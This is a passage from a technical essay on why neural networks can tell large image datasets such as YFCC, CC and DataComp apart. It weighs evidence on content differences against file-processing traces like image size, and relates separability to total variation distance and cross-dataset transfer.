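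Networks can distinguish a dataset even from a deliberate copy of it. Liu and He trained a classifier to tell ImageNet's standard test images from those of its copy, ImageNetV2. With only 8,000 training images from each, it was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. ImageNet models are also less accurate on ImageNetV2, but the experiment does not show that the difference the classifier detects causes this drop.

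### What the accuracy measures

The best possible classifier assigns each image to the dataset in which images of that kind are most common. Suppose there are N datasets, tested in equal numbers, and let pᵢ(x) be the share of dataset i made up of images of kind x. The highest accuracy any classifier can reach is then

(1/N) Σₓ maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

Suppose one dataset is 80% photographs and 20% graphics, another is 20% photographs and 80% graphics, and they are otherwise alike. A classifier that assigns every photograph to the first and every graphic to the second will be 80% accurate, even though both datasets contain both kinds of image. High accuracy can therefore come from different proportions of the same material, and does not imply that a dataset lacks anything the others have.

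A real classifier usually falls short of this limit, so its accuracy on new images is a lower bound on how much the datasets differ. Tommasi and colleagues found in 2015 that a better network can raise the score even when the datasets stay the same.

It is hard to say whether datasets have become less biased since 2011. The 39% that Torralba and Efros reported came from a much weaker classifier choosing among twelve datasets, so it is not comparable with 84.7% on three. Liu and He write that the game has become "way easier" with modern networks and that the problem has not been relieved. Their results show that modern datasets still differ systematically. Testing whether the differences have shrunk would require running the same classifier on old and new datasets separately, with the same number in each test.

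### How people do on the same task

Liu and He also gave the YCD task to 20 volunteers, all researchers with a background in machine learning. Each classified 100 images with no time limit and could freely browse the labeled training images. They averaged 45.4% accuracy, and only two scored above 50%. The 14 who had worked on computer vision did no better on average than the other six.

Fifteen of the volunteers called the task difficult. Before telling the 14 vision researchers the result, Liu and He asked them how accurate they expected a neural network to be. Two said 60%, six said 80%, one said 90%, and five did not answer. So although Liu and He present the network's accuracy as a surprise, most of the researchers who gave a figure came close to it.

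The volunteers associated YFCC with people and scenery, CC with cartoons, and DataComp with products, text and white backgrounds. Liu and He consider some of these cues meaningless because, for example, all three datasets contain people. But a cue can be useful without being exclusive to one dataset. If people appear more often in YFCC, guessing YFCC for pictures of people will beat chance.

Comparing the volunteers with the network is not quite fair, since the network had learned from 3 million labeled images. When Liu and He trained it on 10,000 images per dataset, without altered copies, it scored 43.2%, slightly below the human average. The network's advantage therefore depends partly on the amount of training data and the training method, and the volunteers' low scores do not prove that people cannot see the differences.

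### Memorized images or general patterns

A network with millions of parameters can memorize many training images. To find out whether memorization played a part, Liu and He varied the number of training images and the amount of data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. They cropped images, applied changes such as color shifts or rotation, and mixed pairs of images. Memorizing is harder with more images or more augmentation. The table shows accuracy on new YCD images.

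| Augmentation | 10,000 images per dataset | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 71.9 | 76.8 |
| Random crops | 66.1 | 74.5 | 84.2 |
| Crops and random changes | 70.2 | 78.0 | 85.0 |
| Crops, random changes and mixtures | 72.4 | 80.1 | 84.7 |

Accuracy rose with more images at every level of augmentation. Augmentation also helped at every dataset size, although the last augmentation step made no difference with 1 million images. Ordinary object classifiers behave the same way.

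By contrast, a network can separate the three random subsets of YFCC described at the start only by memorizing which images belong to which subset. Without augmentation, the network fitted its training data with 10,000 images per subset but failed with 100,000. With augmentation, it failed even with 10,000. The 7,000-parameter network is further evidence against memorization, because it seems too small to store the sources of 3 million images.

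Liu and He infer that the YCD classifier learns "semantic patterns", meaning patterns in what the images show. The experiments show that the patterns carry over to new images, but not that they are semantic, since traces of image processing would carry over too. If a dataset's makers had compressed every file in the same way, a classifier could learn to recognize the compression, and more training images would probably help it do so.

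### Features that carry over between tasks

Two further experiments bear more directly on whether the network learns about content. In the first, Liu and He trained linear probes to identify the dataset from the features of a masked autoencoder, a self-supervised model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. When the autoencoder was pretrained on ImageNet, which is not part of YCD, the probe reached 76.2% accuracy. Pretraining on YCD images raised that to 78.4%, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained end to end on the dataset labels.

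So a general-purpose model learns most of the information needed to identify a dataset without being trained to do so. This matters for pretraining in practice because a model's features can differ systematically between sources even if its makers didn't intend it. But a masked autoencoder has to reconstruct pixels, so its features could reflect how images were processed as well as what they show.

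In the reverse experiment, Liu and He froze networks trained only to classify datasets, then trained linear probes on them to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 object classes.

| Source of the frozen features | Accuracy on ImageNet classes |
|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 6.7 |
| Classifying YCD | 27.7 |
| Classifying YCD and WIT | 34.2 |
| Classifying YCD, WIT and LAION | 34.2 |
| Classifying all six datasets | 34.8 |
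| Masked autoencoder | 68.0 |
| MoCo v3, a contrastive method | 76.7 |

Learning to separate datasets gave the networks some ability to recognize objects, although they were trained without labels for what the images showed. Adding WIT helped considerably, while adding LAION made no difference, perhaps because LAION closely resembles DataComp.

This is better evidence of a link to content than the tests for memorization are, but the link could be weak. The best dataset classifier's features did only about half as well as the masked autoencoder's. Training on almost any visual task is also likely to produce edge and texture detectors that beat random weights. And a network can learn something about objects while relying mostly on other cues to identify the dataset.

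### Tests with corrupted images

Liu and He damaged the images to test whether classifiers relied on processing traces. These were marks of JPEG compression, which might differ between datasets, and of color quantization, the rounding of colors to a limited set of values. They applied one kind of damage at a time to both the training and test images, then trained a new classifier. Because the classifier could adapt to the damage, a drop in accuracy would indicate that useful information had been lost. Accuracy on undamaged YCD images was 84.7%.

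| Corruption | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to color | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Blur | 80.9 | 78.1 |
| Reduced resolution (64 × 64 or 32 × 32 pixels) | 78.4 | 68.4 |

Every corruption lowered accuracy, but none brought it close to chance. Liu and He argue that these changes should disrupt compression and color traces, so those traces cannot be the main reason for the high accuracy. The largest drop, at 32 by 32 pixels, is hard to interpret because shrinking an image that much also removes a lot of what it shows.

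The argument depends on the corruptions removing the relevant traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou dispute that they do, and also dispute Liu and He's interpretation of the gains from more training images. Liu and He themselves say that the exact forms of bias behind the network's accuracy remain unclear.

### The same test on text

Web text has recognizable sources too. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, ran the test on seven datasets for pretraining language models. All seven come from Common Crawl, and their makers filtered out poor text and duplicates in broadly similar ways. A classifier with 160 million parameters identified the source of 74.8% of texts from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, where chance is 33.3%. With five datasets, it reached 60.7%, where chance is 20%. Accuracy on pairs ranged from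 69.4% to over 99%. Two machine learning researchers averaged 63% at telling C4 from FineWeb, while the classifier scored about 87%. Datasets from the same archive can evidently still be easy to separate, which suggests that DataComp and LAION are so alike partly because their filters are similar.

Layout explains a large part of the classifier's success on C4 and FineWeb. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. When they had a language model rewrite the texts, accuracy was 79.5% if the instructions were only to preserve length and content, and 66.0% if they also discouraged formatting. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared scored 63.5%, so the datasets differ in vocabulary as well. Mansour and Heckel originally called these differences "bias" but switched to "fingerprints" to avoid confusion with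 social bias.

The test also works on records of people talking to chatbots. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) collected conversations from seven datasets, hid the chatbots' replies and deleted telltale markers, such as the placeholders that one dataset uses for names. A linear probe identified the dataset from the users' messages 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance.

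Suh and Chang then checked whether differences in topic, purpose, kind of follow-up, and length could explain this. For three pairs of datasets, they selected conversations so that both sides had the same mix of each. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 74.9% and 83.2%, with chance at 50%. So two datasets can look balanced on every category their makers measured and still be easy for a classifier to tell apart.

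## Whether the networks recognize image content or traces of file processing

The 84.7% accuracy on YCD does not show whether the networks rely on differences in content, such as more landscapes in one dataset and more product shots in another, or on traces of file processing. Only differences in content would mean that the datasets represent the world differently.

Saleknia and Sabokrou write s for what an image shows and n for everything else about it. Applying the earlier formula for the best possible accuracy to s alone would give the highest accuracy achievable from content alone, which measures how much the datasets differ in content.

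No procedure separates s from n perfectly, so researchers cannot compute this limit. But the accuracy of any classifier that uses only content is a lower bound on it.

How much the datasets differ in content does not by itself determine which cue a network uses. A network may rely on traces of file processing if they are easier to learn, even when the content would have been enough to tell the datasets apart.

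### Classifying transformed images

Zeng and colleagues looked for the content difference by reducing images to one kind of information at a time. For example, they turned every YCD image into a depth map, trained a new network on 1 million maps from each dataset, and tested it on maps it had not seen. They did the same with outlines, captions and other reduced versions. With three datasets, chance accuracy is 33.3%.

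| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0 |
| Fine detail only | 79.2 |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4 |
| Object outlines | 73.2 |
| Depth maps | 73.1 |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4 |
| Segmentation maps | 69.8 |
| Paragraph-long captions | 66.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 63.8 |
| Labeled boxes around objects | 61.9 |
| New images generated from the short captions | 58.1 |
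| A list of which objects are present | about 52 |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| Average color | 48.5 |

(A segmentation map colors each pixel by category, such as wall, building or sky.)

The best evidence that the datasets differ in content comes from captions. LLaVA 1.5, a model that describes images in words, captioned the images, and a text classifier then predicted each image's dataset from the caption alone. Its accuracy was more than 30 percentage points above chance. A caption has no pixels, so it can carry little information about the original file's size or compression.

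Cruder descriptions of the images also helped identify their dataset. Zeng and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier to identify each image's main object, then assigned the image to the dataset with the most images of that object. This rule, which required no further training, was right 50.4% of the time. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, was right on 52.9% of new captions when given only 120 examples from each dataset.

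One image generator made all the images generated from captions, so compression marks in the original files could affect them only through the captions' wording. A classifier still identified the source dataset of 58.1% of these images.

The other results are harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues take the 77.4% for rebuilt images as a sign that processing traces matter less than content. The autoencoder reduces each picture to a much smaller code before rebuilding it, which should remove many compression marks. But a blurred photograph will probably still look blurred after rebuilding, so if blur reveals the original size, this test does not rule out size as a cue.

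Outlines and depth maps may have a similar problem. They contain no object names, yet they separated the datasets better than segmentation maps did. One explanation is that the scenes have different shapes, since a mug on a white background has a simpler depth map than a street. Another is that the maps retain traces of the original image's dimensions, because Zeng and colleagues made most of them before the final resizing to 224 pixels. An outline drawn on a 100-pixel image would become thicker when enlarged, while one drawn on a 500-pixel image would become thinner when reduced. This second explanation is an inference from their procedure, and they did not test it. Captions avoid the problem because resizing does not affect text.

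Fine detail was almost as informative as the whole image. Cutting images into 16-pixel squares and shuffling them also lowered accuracy by only a point or two. Both results fit the processing explanation, because resizing and compression mostly affect fine detail. They also fit a content explanation, because a small patch is often enough to distinguish a photograph from a flat graphic.

### What the datasets show

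Zeng and colleagues also described the content differences, using object counts, common words in the captions, and summaries by language models. These methods gave similar results:

- YFCC has many outdoor scenes, people and group activities. It also has the most kinds of object per image, and its pictures are darker on average.
- DataComp has many products, logos and other graphics, often on plain white backgrounds. It has few people and the fewest kinds of object per image.
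- CC falls between the two, with social events and city scenes alongside rooms, clothing and designs.

The datasets' contents may differ because of how each was built. Flickr users upload personal photographs and landscapes, while web pages contain advertisements and illustrations. DataComp's makers kept images that resembled ImageNet's, which tend to show a single object. Zeng and colleagues suggest that DataComp's CLIP filter may also have favored pictures containing text, because these match their captions well.

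Saleknia and Sabokrou agree that some content differences exist. They sorted images into three groups by visual similarity, matched each group to a dataset, and examined the correctly matched images. Those from CC mostly showed people, clothing or indoor scenes, those from DataComp looked commercial, and those from YFCC showed nature, streets or vehicles. They used CLIP to check these themes, and it assigned 84% to 86% of each dataset's images to the expected theme.

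Those percentages do not describe the datasets as a whole. If one group consists mainly of outdoor scenes, the YFCC images in it will mostly be outdoor scenes, whatever the rest of YFCC looks like. The themes still broadly agree with those of Zeng and colleagues, and with what Liu and He's volunteers noticed.

### How an image's original size survives resizing

Liu and He resized the images, which hid their original dimensions from the network, but resizing leaves other traces. Enlarging a 100-pixel picture to 224 pixels means filling in pixels between the original ones, which makes the picture soft. Shrinking a 1,000-pixel picture discards detail and leaves sharp edges close together. A network could learn to recognize these effects without knowing the original dimensions.

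Image size would be a useful cue because the datasets differ in how large their images are. Saleknia and Sabokrou measured size as the average of height and width. DataComp images are the most common of the three around 100 pixels, and CC images are the most common around 640 pixels. YFCC's sizes fall in a narrow range. Their three networks made most of their mistakes at sizes where the datasets overlap, which suggests, but does not establish, that the networks use size.

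In a more direct test, networks trained on YCD classified generated textures that depict nothing, 1,000 at each of two sizes. For each size, the table shows how many textures each network assigned to the dataset most common at that size.

| Network | 100-pixel textures called DataComp | 640-pixel textures called CC |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 808 | 510 |
| MViTv2 | 746 | 493 |
| EfficientViT | 831 | 571 |

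At 640 pixels, the networks assigned only 226 to 260 of the textures to DataComp. Changing the size changed their answers even though the pictures had no subject, which is good evidence that the networks respond to size. The test does not measure how much they rely on size when classifying real photographs, where people, products and landscapes can also serve as cues.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to remove the marks of resizing. They shrank every image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, so that all the images went through a similar final step. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Some of this drop probably reflects lost image detail, and they acknowledge that the procedure reduced the resizing marks but did not remove them all. The drop could therefore overstate or understate the role of size.

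Liu and He's results suggest that the amount of training data also matters. Reducing images to 64 by 64 pixels lowered their network's accuracy by only about 6 points, while the less severe two-step resizing lowered accuracy by 13 to 18 points. Their network was trained on a hundred times as many images, which may have helped it learn subtler differences in content and depend less on image size. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiments differ in other ways.

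In one experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained networks on "residual images," the difference between each picture and a copy resized to 224 pixels and then back to its original size. Networks trained on these differences alone were 88% to 89% accurate, better than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

The residuals contain image content as well as the resizing marks that Saleknia and Sabokrou take them to isolate. Most of the detail lost when a picture is shrunk is in its edges and textures, so these appear in the residual, often as visible outlines. Using residuals also makes a picture's original size more obvious than it is in normal training, because a large picture loses a lot of detail when reduced to 224 pixels, while a small one loses almost nothing and leaves a nearly blank residual. The high accuracy shows that the residuals contain enough information to identify a dataset,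 but not that a network trained on ordinary images uses the same information.

Their explanation for why accuracy rises with more training images is less convincing. They suggest that a larger sample gives the network a better estimate of the distribution of image sizes in each dataset. But in their own measurements, 2,000 CC images already reproduce the full distribution almost perfectly. Liu and He's network kept improving with far more images than that, so it was either still learning to infer size from faint marks or learning something besides size.

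Size and content may also be linked. If small files are more often product pictures, a network could identify the same DataComp images by their softness or their white backgrounds. There would then be no single correct way to divide its accuracy between the two cues.

### What image encoders store about files and cameras

Networks can pick up processing traces even when no one trains them to identify datasets. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 pretrained image encoders. They altered ImageNet photographs in ways that are often invisible to people, using six JPEG settings, three levels of sharpening and three amounts of resizing. Then they trained linear probes to identify which setting had been applied to each image.

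CLIP-type encoders stored the most information about processing. For each of the three alterations, the processing could be identified from some of these encoders with more than 80% accuracy, against chance levels of 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2, generally stored the least.

CLIP-type encoders also captured information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues collected Flickr photographs taken with known cameras and covered the central 95% of each image to hide most of its content. All the CLIP-type encoders still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

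These traces can affect a model's predictions about content. In one test, Ramos and colleagues identified the object in an image by finding labeled images with similar encoder features. They chose the compression settings so that images of the wrong objects matched the test image's setting and images of the right object did not, which noticeably lowered accuracy for the most sensitive encoders. When they assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal.

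Traces of file processing do the most harm when they correlate with the label. They may well do so in dataset classification, because all the images in a dataset pass through the same collection process. If they do, a network trained to name the dataset can improve its accuracy by using them.

To test the effect of cameras, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects or scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other among unrelated pictures. Some encoders were nearly perfect at this but fell below 85% when the unrelated pictures came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. An encoder can thus represent two different scenes as more alike than two pictures of the same scene when the different scenes were taken with the same type of camera.

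The training method may explain why CLIP-type encoders are more sensitive to file processing. Self-supervised methods usually train a network to ignore changes in color, blur and cropping, while CLIP training uses few such changes. When Ramos and colleagues added color changes and blur to CLIP's training, the encoder stored much less information about processing. This cannot be the whole explanation, since some SigLIP models store relatively little information about compression even though they were trained without these changes.

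### Why clustering can miss a real difference

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that removing traces one at a time is hopeless, because a network trained on dataset labels will learn to use another. They propose clustering instead. Their method represents each image by its DINOv2 features, compresses these to 20 numbers, and sorts the images into as many clusters as there are datasets, without using the dataset labels. It then pairs clusters with datasets to maximize accuracy.

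They chose DINOv2 because its training discourages it from encoding traces of file processing. They reason that images from the same dataset should cluster together if the datasets differ in content. They compared the results with those of classifiers that use the same DINOv2 network but learn from labels. The right-hand column shows a separate test, described below.

| Method | YCD | Five datasets | Original or artificially enlarged |
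|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Clustering | 47.0 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Linear probe | 66.9 | 48.9 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.7 | 70.4 | 95.4 |

On YCD, clustering was 47.0% accurate, which Saleknia and Sabokrou call near chance. They conclude that most of the separation found by trained classifiers comes from superficial cues. Larger DINOv2 models and other clustering methods gave almost the same result. Without the compression to 20 numbers, accuracy fell to 40.0%.

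The conclusion assumes that clustering would detect a content difference if there were one. Suppose datasets A and B each contain 1,000 images, half indoors and half outdoors. Dataset A is 80% photographs and 20% drawings, and dataset B is the reverse.

| | Indoor photographs | Indoor drawings | Outdoor photographs | Outdoor drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Dataset B | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 |

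If the features vary most between indoor and outdoor scenes, two clusters will probably follow that division. Each cluster will then contain 500 images from each dataset, so clustering will be 50% accurate, which is chance. A trained classifier can still reach 80% accuracy by separating photographs from drawings. The datasets differ greatly in content, but clustering has sorted the images by whether they show indoor or outdoor scenes.

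Saleknia and Sabokrou's test with enlarged images shows the same weakness. They used a neural network to enlarge DataComp images without changing the content, then checked whether each method could tell the enlarged images from the originals. Clustering scored 50.0%, and a linear probe on the same kind of features scored 76.6%. They count this as a success for clustering because the difference has nothing to do with content. But the probe's result means that the features contained a systematic difference that clustering did not detect. Clustering does not separate processing differences from content differences, so it could miss a modest content difference just as easily.

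In tests on standard datasets, the method worked as intended. For example, it recovered the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy. That task is much easier than separating YFCC, CC and DataComp, because DINOv2's features vary strongly between kinds of object, and those three datasets all contain people, buildings, animals and products, though in different proportions.

Clustering researchers give a similar warning about relying on labels. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) points out that two labeled classes can form a single dense cluster, which makes the labels a poor standard for judging the result. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) states that a low score for agreement with labels does not necessarily mean the grouping is poor. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*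 (2026) notes that the same images can have several reasonable groupings, such as by activity, location or color.

Saleknia and Sabokrou anticipated part of this objection. Three clusters might be too few to reveal finer content differences, so they tried every number from two to ten. In the example above, four clusters could separate all four kinds of image and reveal the difference. They measured agreement with the dataset labels by normalized mutual information,

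NMI = 2I / (H(C) + H(Ĉ))

where I is the information that the clusters give about the datasets, and H(C) and H(Ĉ) measure how evenly the images are spread over the datasets and over the clusters. They report it on a scale from 0 to 100. It was 6.6 with three clusters and 7.4 with ten, and they infer from this lack of growth that the datasets overlap in content.

But H(Ĉ) normally rises with the number of clusters, which lowers the NMI. If the clusters are about equal in size, these figures imply that the mutual information I grew by roughly 70% from three clusters to ten. Finer clusters carried more information about the datasets, though the total was still small.

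NMI can also be low when a difference is useful for classification. In the example, clusters that separated photographs from drawings perfectly would have an NMI of only about 28, even though guessing the dataset from the cluster would be right 80% of the time.

Clustering accuracy is therefore best read as another lower limit. Once each cluster has a dataset's name, the method is a simple classifier, and a better one might be more accurate. If both the clusters and the captions reflect only content, then content alone is enough to reach at least the captions' 66.1% accuracy. The lower clustering score of 47.0% does not contradict this.

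### Whether captions could carry processing traces

The argument from captions would fail if processing traces affected the captions' content. This is possible because LLaVA 1.5 gets its visual information from a CLIP encoder, the type that Ramos and colleagues found most sensitive to processing. Given a small, soft image, LLaVA might write "blurry," leave out background objects, or choose vaguer words. The list of objects has a similar weakness, because a detector may find fewer objects in a small image. Some of YFCC's apparent variety could have arisen this way.

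This is an inference, and none of these studies measured the effect. It would have to be large to explain the whole result, since the captions beat chance by 30 points or more. The distinguishing themes also concern people, streets, rooms and products, with little about blur or sharpness. Traces seem more likely to account for a few points of the captions' accuracy than for most of it. Researchers could easily test this by saving the same pictures at several sizes and compression levels, having LLaVA describe each version, and checking whether a classifier can tell from the descriptions which version is which.

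A study of generated images shows why captions are nevertheless better evidence than depth maps. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) had four image generators produce 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images from the same prompts. Neither the requested subjects nor the original image sizes differed between generators, yet a ResNet-50 identified the generator with 100% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

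Peng and colleagues then reduced the images to one kind of information at a time, much as Zeng and colleagues had done.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 38 measurements of texture | 99.8 |
| Depth maps | 87.7 |
| Object masks | 59.5 |
| Captions describing the background | 71–72 |
| Captions describing the style | 66–69 |

Accuracy also stayed above 99% on images passed through an autoencoder, and was 100% at 32 by 32 pixels. So a signal can remain in depth maps, autoencoder outputs and very low-resolution images even when the requested subjects are the same. Zeng and colleagues' results with depth maps and rebuilt images therefore do not establish that YFCC, CC and DataComp show different subjects.

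The captions in this study revealed differences that were visible in the pictures. For example, one generator tended to produce backgrounds in warm colors, and another tended to produce dark and green ones. Style and setting count as content here, so the result fits the view that captions mostly reflect content. It also means that captions can separate collections with the same subjects.

The comparison has limits, because image generators may leave much stronger marks than cameras and websites do. Peng and colleagues, who published in November 2026, also do not discuss Saleknia and Sabokrou's argument about original size.

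### How to measure the share of each

The evidence in the two main studies conflicts less than their conclusions do. Saleknia and Sabokrou give good evidence that networks use the images' original size, and Zeng and colleagues give good evidence that the datasets also differ in content, enough to identify the source of about two-thirds of the images. Saleknia and Sabokrou are probably right that supervised classification overstates content differences, since its accuracy also reflects any processing traces the network finds. Their claim that the overstatement is overwhelming relies heavily on clustering and is much less certain.

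Subtracting the 66.1% accuracy on captions from the 82.0% on original images does not give the share due to traces either. Some of the 16-point difference surely comes from content that captions leave out, such as composition or a drawing's exact look. The network may also use size to classify many images that it could have classified by content.

Research on detecting AI-generated images suggests a better test. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found that real and generated images in a widely used dataset differed in compression and size, and that detectors had learned these differences. Removing the differences made the detectors more robust to compression and substantially changed how well detectors trained on one generator's images worked on another's.

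A similar experiment on YCD could start with a classifier that receives only each file's width, height and compression level. Its accuracy would show how well these properties alone identify the source dataset. Researchers could then select images so that all three datasets had the same mix of sizes and compression levels, save every file the same way, and train a new network. Any accuracy above chance would have to come from content or from some other trace, such as the camera's sharpening.

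Classifying captions of the same matched images would help separate those possibilities. If caption accuracy stayed near 66%, neither size nor compression could explain it. If it fell sharply, the captions might have carried information about the files, or the matching might have removed certain kinds of picture, such as small product shots.

Researchers could also do the reverse and match images by content while leaving the files unchanged. For each YFCC picture of a dog on a beach, for example, they would look for similar pictures in CC and DataComp. The remaining accuracy would show how well traces, along with any content the matching missed, identify a dataset. Running both versions with 10,000 and with 1 million training images per dataset would test whether networks rely less on size when they have more examples.

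## What telling datasets apart implies about generalization

Networks can tell web datasets apart, whether they use content, processing traces or both. Saleknia and Sabokrou trace the argument that this implies dataset bias back to Torralba and Efros. If the datasets were all fair samples of the same visual world, networks could not tell them apart, so at most one of them is a fair sample.

If two datasets can be told apart, they can't both be fair samples of the same world. But their makers may have meant to represent different things. If one team wants to represent Flickr and another wants to represent all web pages, both datasets can be fair samples of their own targets. The conclusion also depends on whether differences in image processing count as bias. Saving every photograph at a lower quality makes a collection a poor sample of image files, but doesn't make it a worse sample of scenes.

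The argument does not concern accuracy, so concluding that a model trained on one dataset will do badly on another requires two more assumptions. The difference between the datasets must matter for the model's task, and the model must be unable to handle it. Either assumption can be false. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) treat this as a separate problem in *A theory of learning from different domains*, where they ask under what conditions a classifier trained on one source should work on another.

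### What the best possible accuracy measures

Take any set of images, such as all drawings, and compare its share of dataset P with its share of dataset Q. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference that any set of images can give:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The total variation distance between two datasets' distributions, P and Q, is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) describes it as the fraction of P that would have to change to match Q.

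If a test draws equally from P and Q, then

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

The best classifier labels an image "Q" if it is more common in Q than in P, and "P" otherwise. If A is the set of images it labels "Q", it correctly labels a share Q(A) of Q's images and 1 − P(A) of P's, for an average accuracy of (1 + Q(A) − P(A))/2. For this A, Q(A) − P(A) equals TV, so the average accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the same result as an error rate, 1/2 − TV/2.

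A real classifier's accuracy is a lower bound on the best possible classifier's, so the total variation distance (TV) is at least twice the real classifier's accuracy minus 1. The classifier separated ImageNet's test images from ImageNetV2's with 81.8% accuracy, so the TV between them is at least 0.636.

As given earlier, the best possible accuracy for K equally likely datasets is (1/K) Σₓ maxᵢ pᵢ(x), where pᵢ(x) is the share of dataset i made up of images of kind x. The sum is the combined size of the datasets, counting shared material only once. It equals 1 if the datasets are identical and K if they do not overlap. For two datasets, it equals 1 + TV. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) gives a more general version of this limit, stated as an error rate.

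On YCD, 84.7% accuracy means the combined size is at least 2.54 out of a possible 3. Any one of the three datasets contributes 1, and each of the other two adds at most its TV distance from that dataset. Those two distances must therefore sum to at least 1.54, an average of at least 0.77. *Exact upper and lower bounds on the misclassification probability* (Pinelis, 2017) derives the tightest possible bounds of this type. By this measure the datasets are far apart, although processing traces count toward the distance as much as content does.

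TV also limits how much accuracy a model can lose. If A is the set of images that an object classifier gets wrong, its share of P and its share of Q differ by at most TV. The classifier's accuracy on the two datasets therefore also differs by at most TV, provided that each image has the same correct label in both. The actual loss can be much smaller. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the limit is at least 64 percentage points, while ImageNet models typically lose about 12.

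A low score in dataset classification also doesn't guarantee a small loss. The upper bound on that loss depends on the true total variation distance between the datasets, and a weak classifier may have missed most of the difference.

### A watermark and a missing group

Suppose every image in dataset B has an invisible watermark, and dataset A is otherwise alike but has none. A dataset classifier that detects the watermark is 100% accurate, and the total variation distance (TV) between the datasets is 1. But an object classifier that ignores the watermark is exactly as accurate on B as on A. In real datasets, resizing leaves similar marks, though they identify the dataset less reliably.

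The watermark becomes harmful if a model trains on both datasets and the mark is correlated with the labels. If most of the dogs come from B and most of the cats from A, the mark predicts "dog", and a model that relies on it will misclassify marked cats. The accuracy of a dataset classifier does not measure this correlation.

Suppose instead that 99% of B is just like A, the other 1% belongs to a group of images that A lacks, and a model trained on A gets every image in that group wrong. In a collection the size of DataComp, that 1% would be 14 million images. TV is 0.01, so even the best dataset classifier is right only 50.5% of the time. With 10,000 test images from each dataset, the standard error is about 0.35 points, so a researcher could easily mistake that score for chance. If the model scored 90% overall on A, it would still score 89.1% on B.

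Michel and Näf simulated almost the same situation, using random points with 12 coordinates instead of images. They drew two samples from the same distribution, except that 1% of the second sample came from a shifted group. A standard classifier did no better than chance on 10,000 points from each sample. They then had it label a point "second sample" only when its estimated probability was above 70%, instead of the usual 50%. With this threshold, it gave that label to 75 points from the second sample and 13 from the first, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

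The group was detectable, but the usual accuracy score didn't show it. Researchers who use dataset classification to look for gaps should therefore examine the images the classifier is most confident about, as well as its average score.

### Models trained on one web dataset and tested on another

How easily datasets can be told apart does not show how well models transfer, so researchers have to test transfer directly. Liu and He did this for the six pretraining datasets, using the loss of MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, because the datasets have no common set of labels. The loss is lower when a network is better at matching two altered copies of the same photograph among copies of many others.

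They trained one model on each dataset and another on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images. Each column of the table is one model, and each row gives the models' losses on new images from one dataset.

| Tested on | YFCC model | CC model | DataComp model | WIT model | LAION model | ImageNet model | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 1.761 | 1.971 | 2.216 | 1.969 | 2.332 | 1.941 | 1.940 |
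| CC | 2.202 | 1.759 | 1.891 | 2.059 | 1.902 | 2.077 | 1.841 |
| DataComp | 2.668 | 1.885 | 1.772 | 2.238 | 1.787 | 2.040 | 1.822 |
| WIT | 2.083 | 2.012 | 2.161 | 1.742 | 2.236 | 2.157 | 1.915 |
| LAION | 2.764 | 1.874 | 1.801 | 2.288 | 1.779 | 2.233 | 1.847 |
| ImageNet | 2.026 | 1.970 | 2.023 | 2.004 | 2.097 | 1.742 | 1.860 |
| Average | 2.251 | 1.912 | 1.977 | 2.050 | 2.022 | 2.032 | 1.871 |

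On every dataset, the model trained on that dataset has the lowest loss. On LAION images, the model trained on LAION has a loss of 1.779, while the one trained on YFCC has a loss of 2.764. Liu and He conclude that generalizing across datasets is still a problem, even with larger and more varied data.

The losses also show some connection between how hard datasets are to tell apart and how well models transfer between them. CC, DataComp and LAION were the hardest three for a network to tell apart. When a model trained on one of these is tested on another, its loss is at most 0.143 higher than that of the model trained on the second dataset. For every other pair of datasets, the increase is at least 0.180 in either direction.

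But separability cannot fully explain how well models transfer, because total variation distance (TV) is the same in both directions and transfer is not. On LAION, the model trained on YFCC has a loss 0.985 higher than the model trained on LAION. On YFCC, the LAION model's loss is only 0.571 higher than the YFCC model's. One likely reason is that the web contains plenty of ordinary photographs, while Flickr contains few advertisements and product shots.

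### Why these losses are weaker evidence than accuracy

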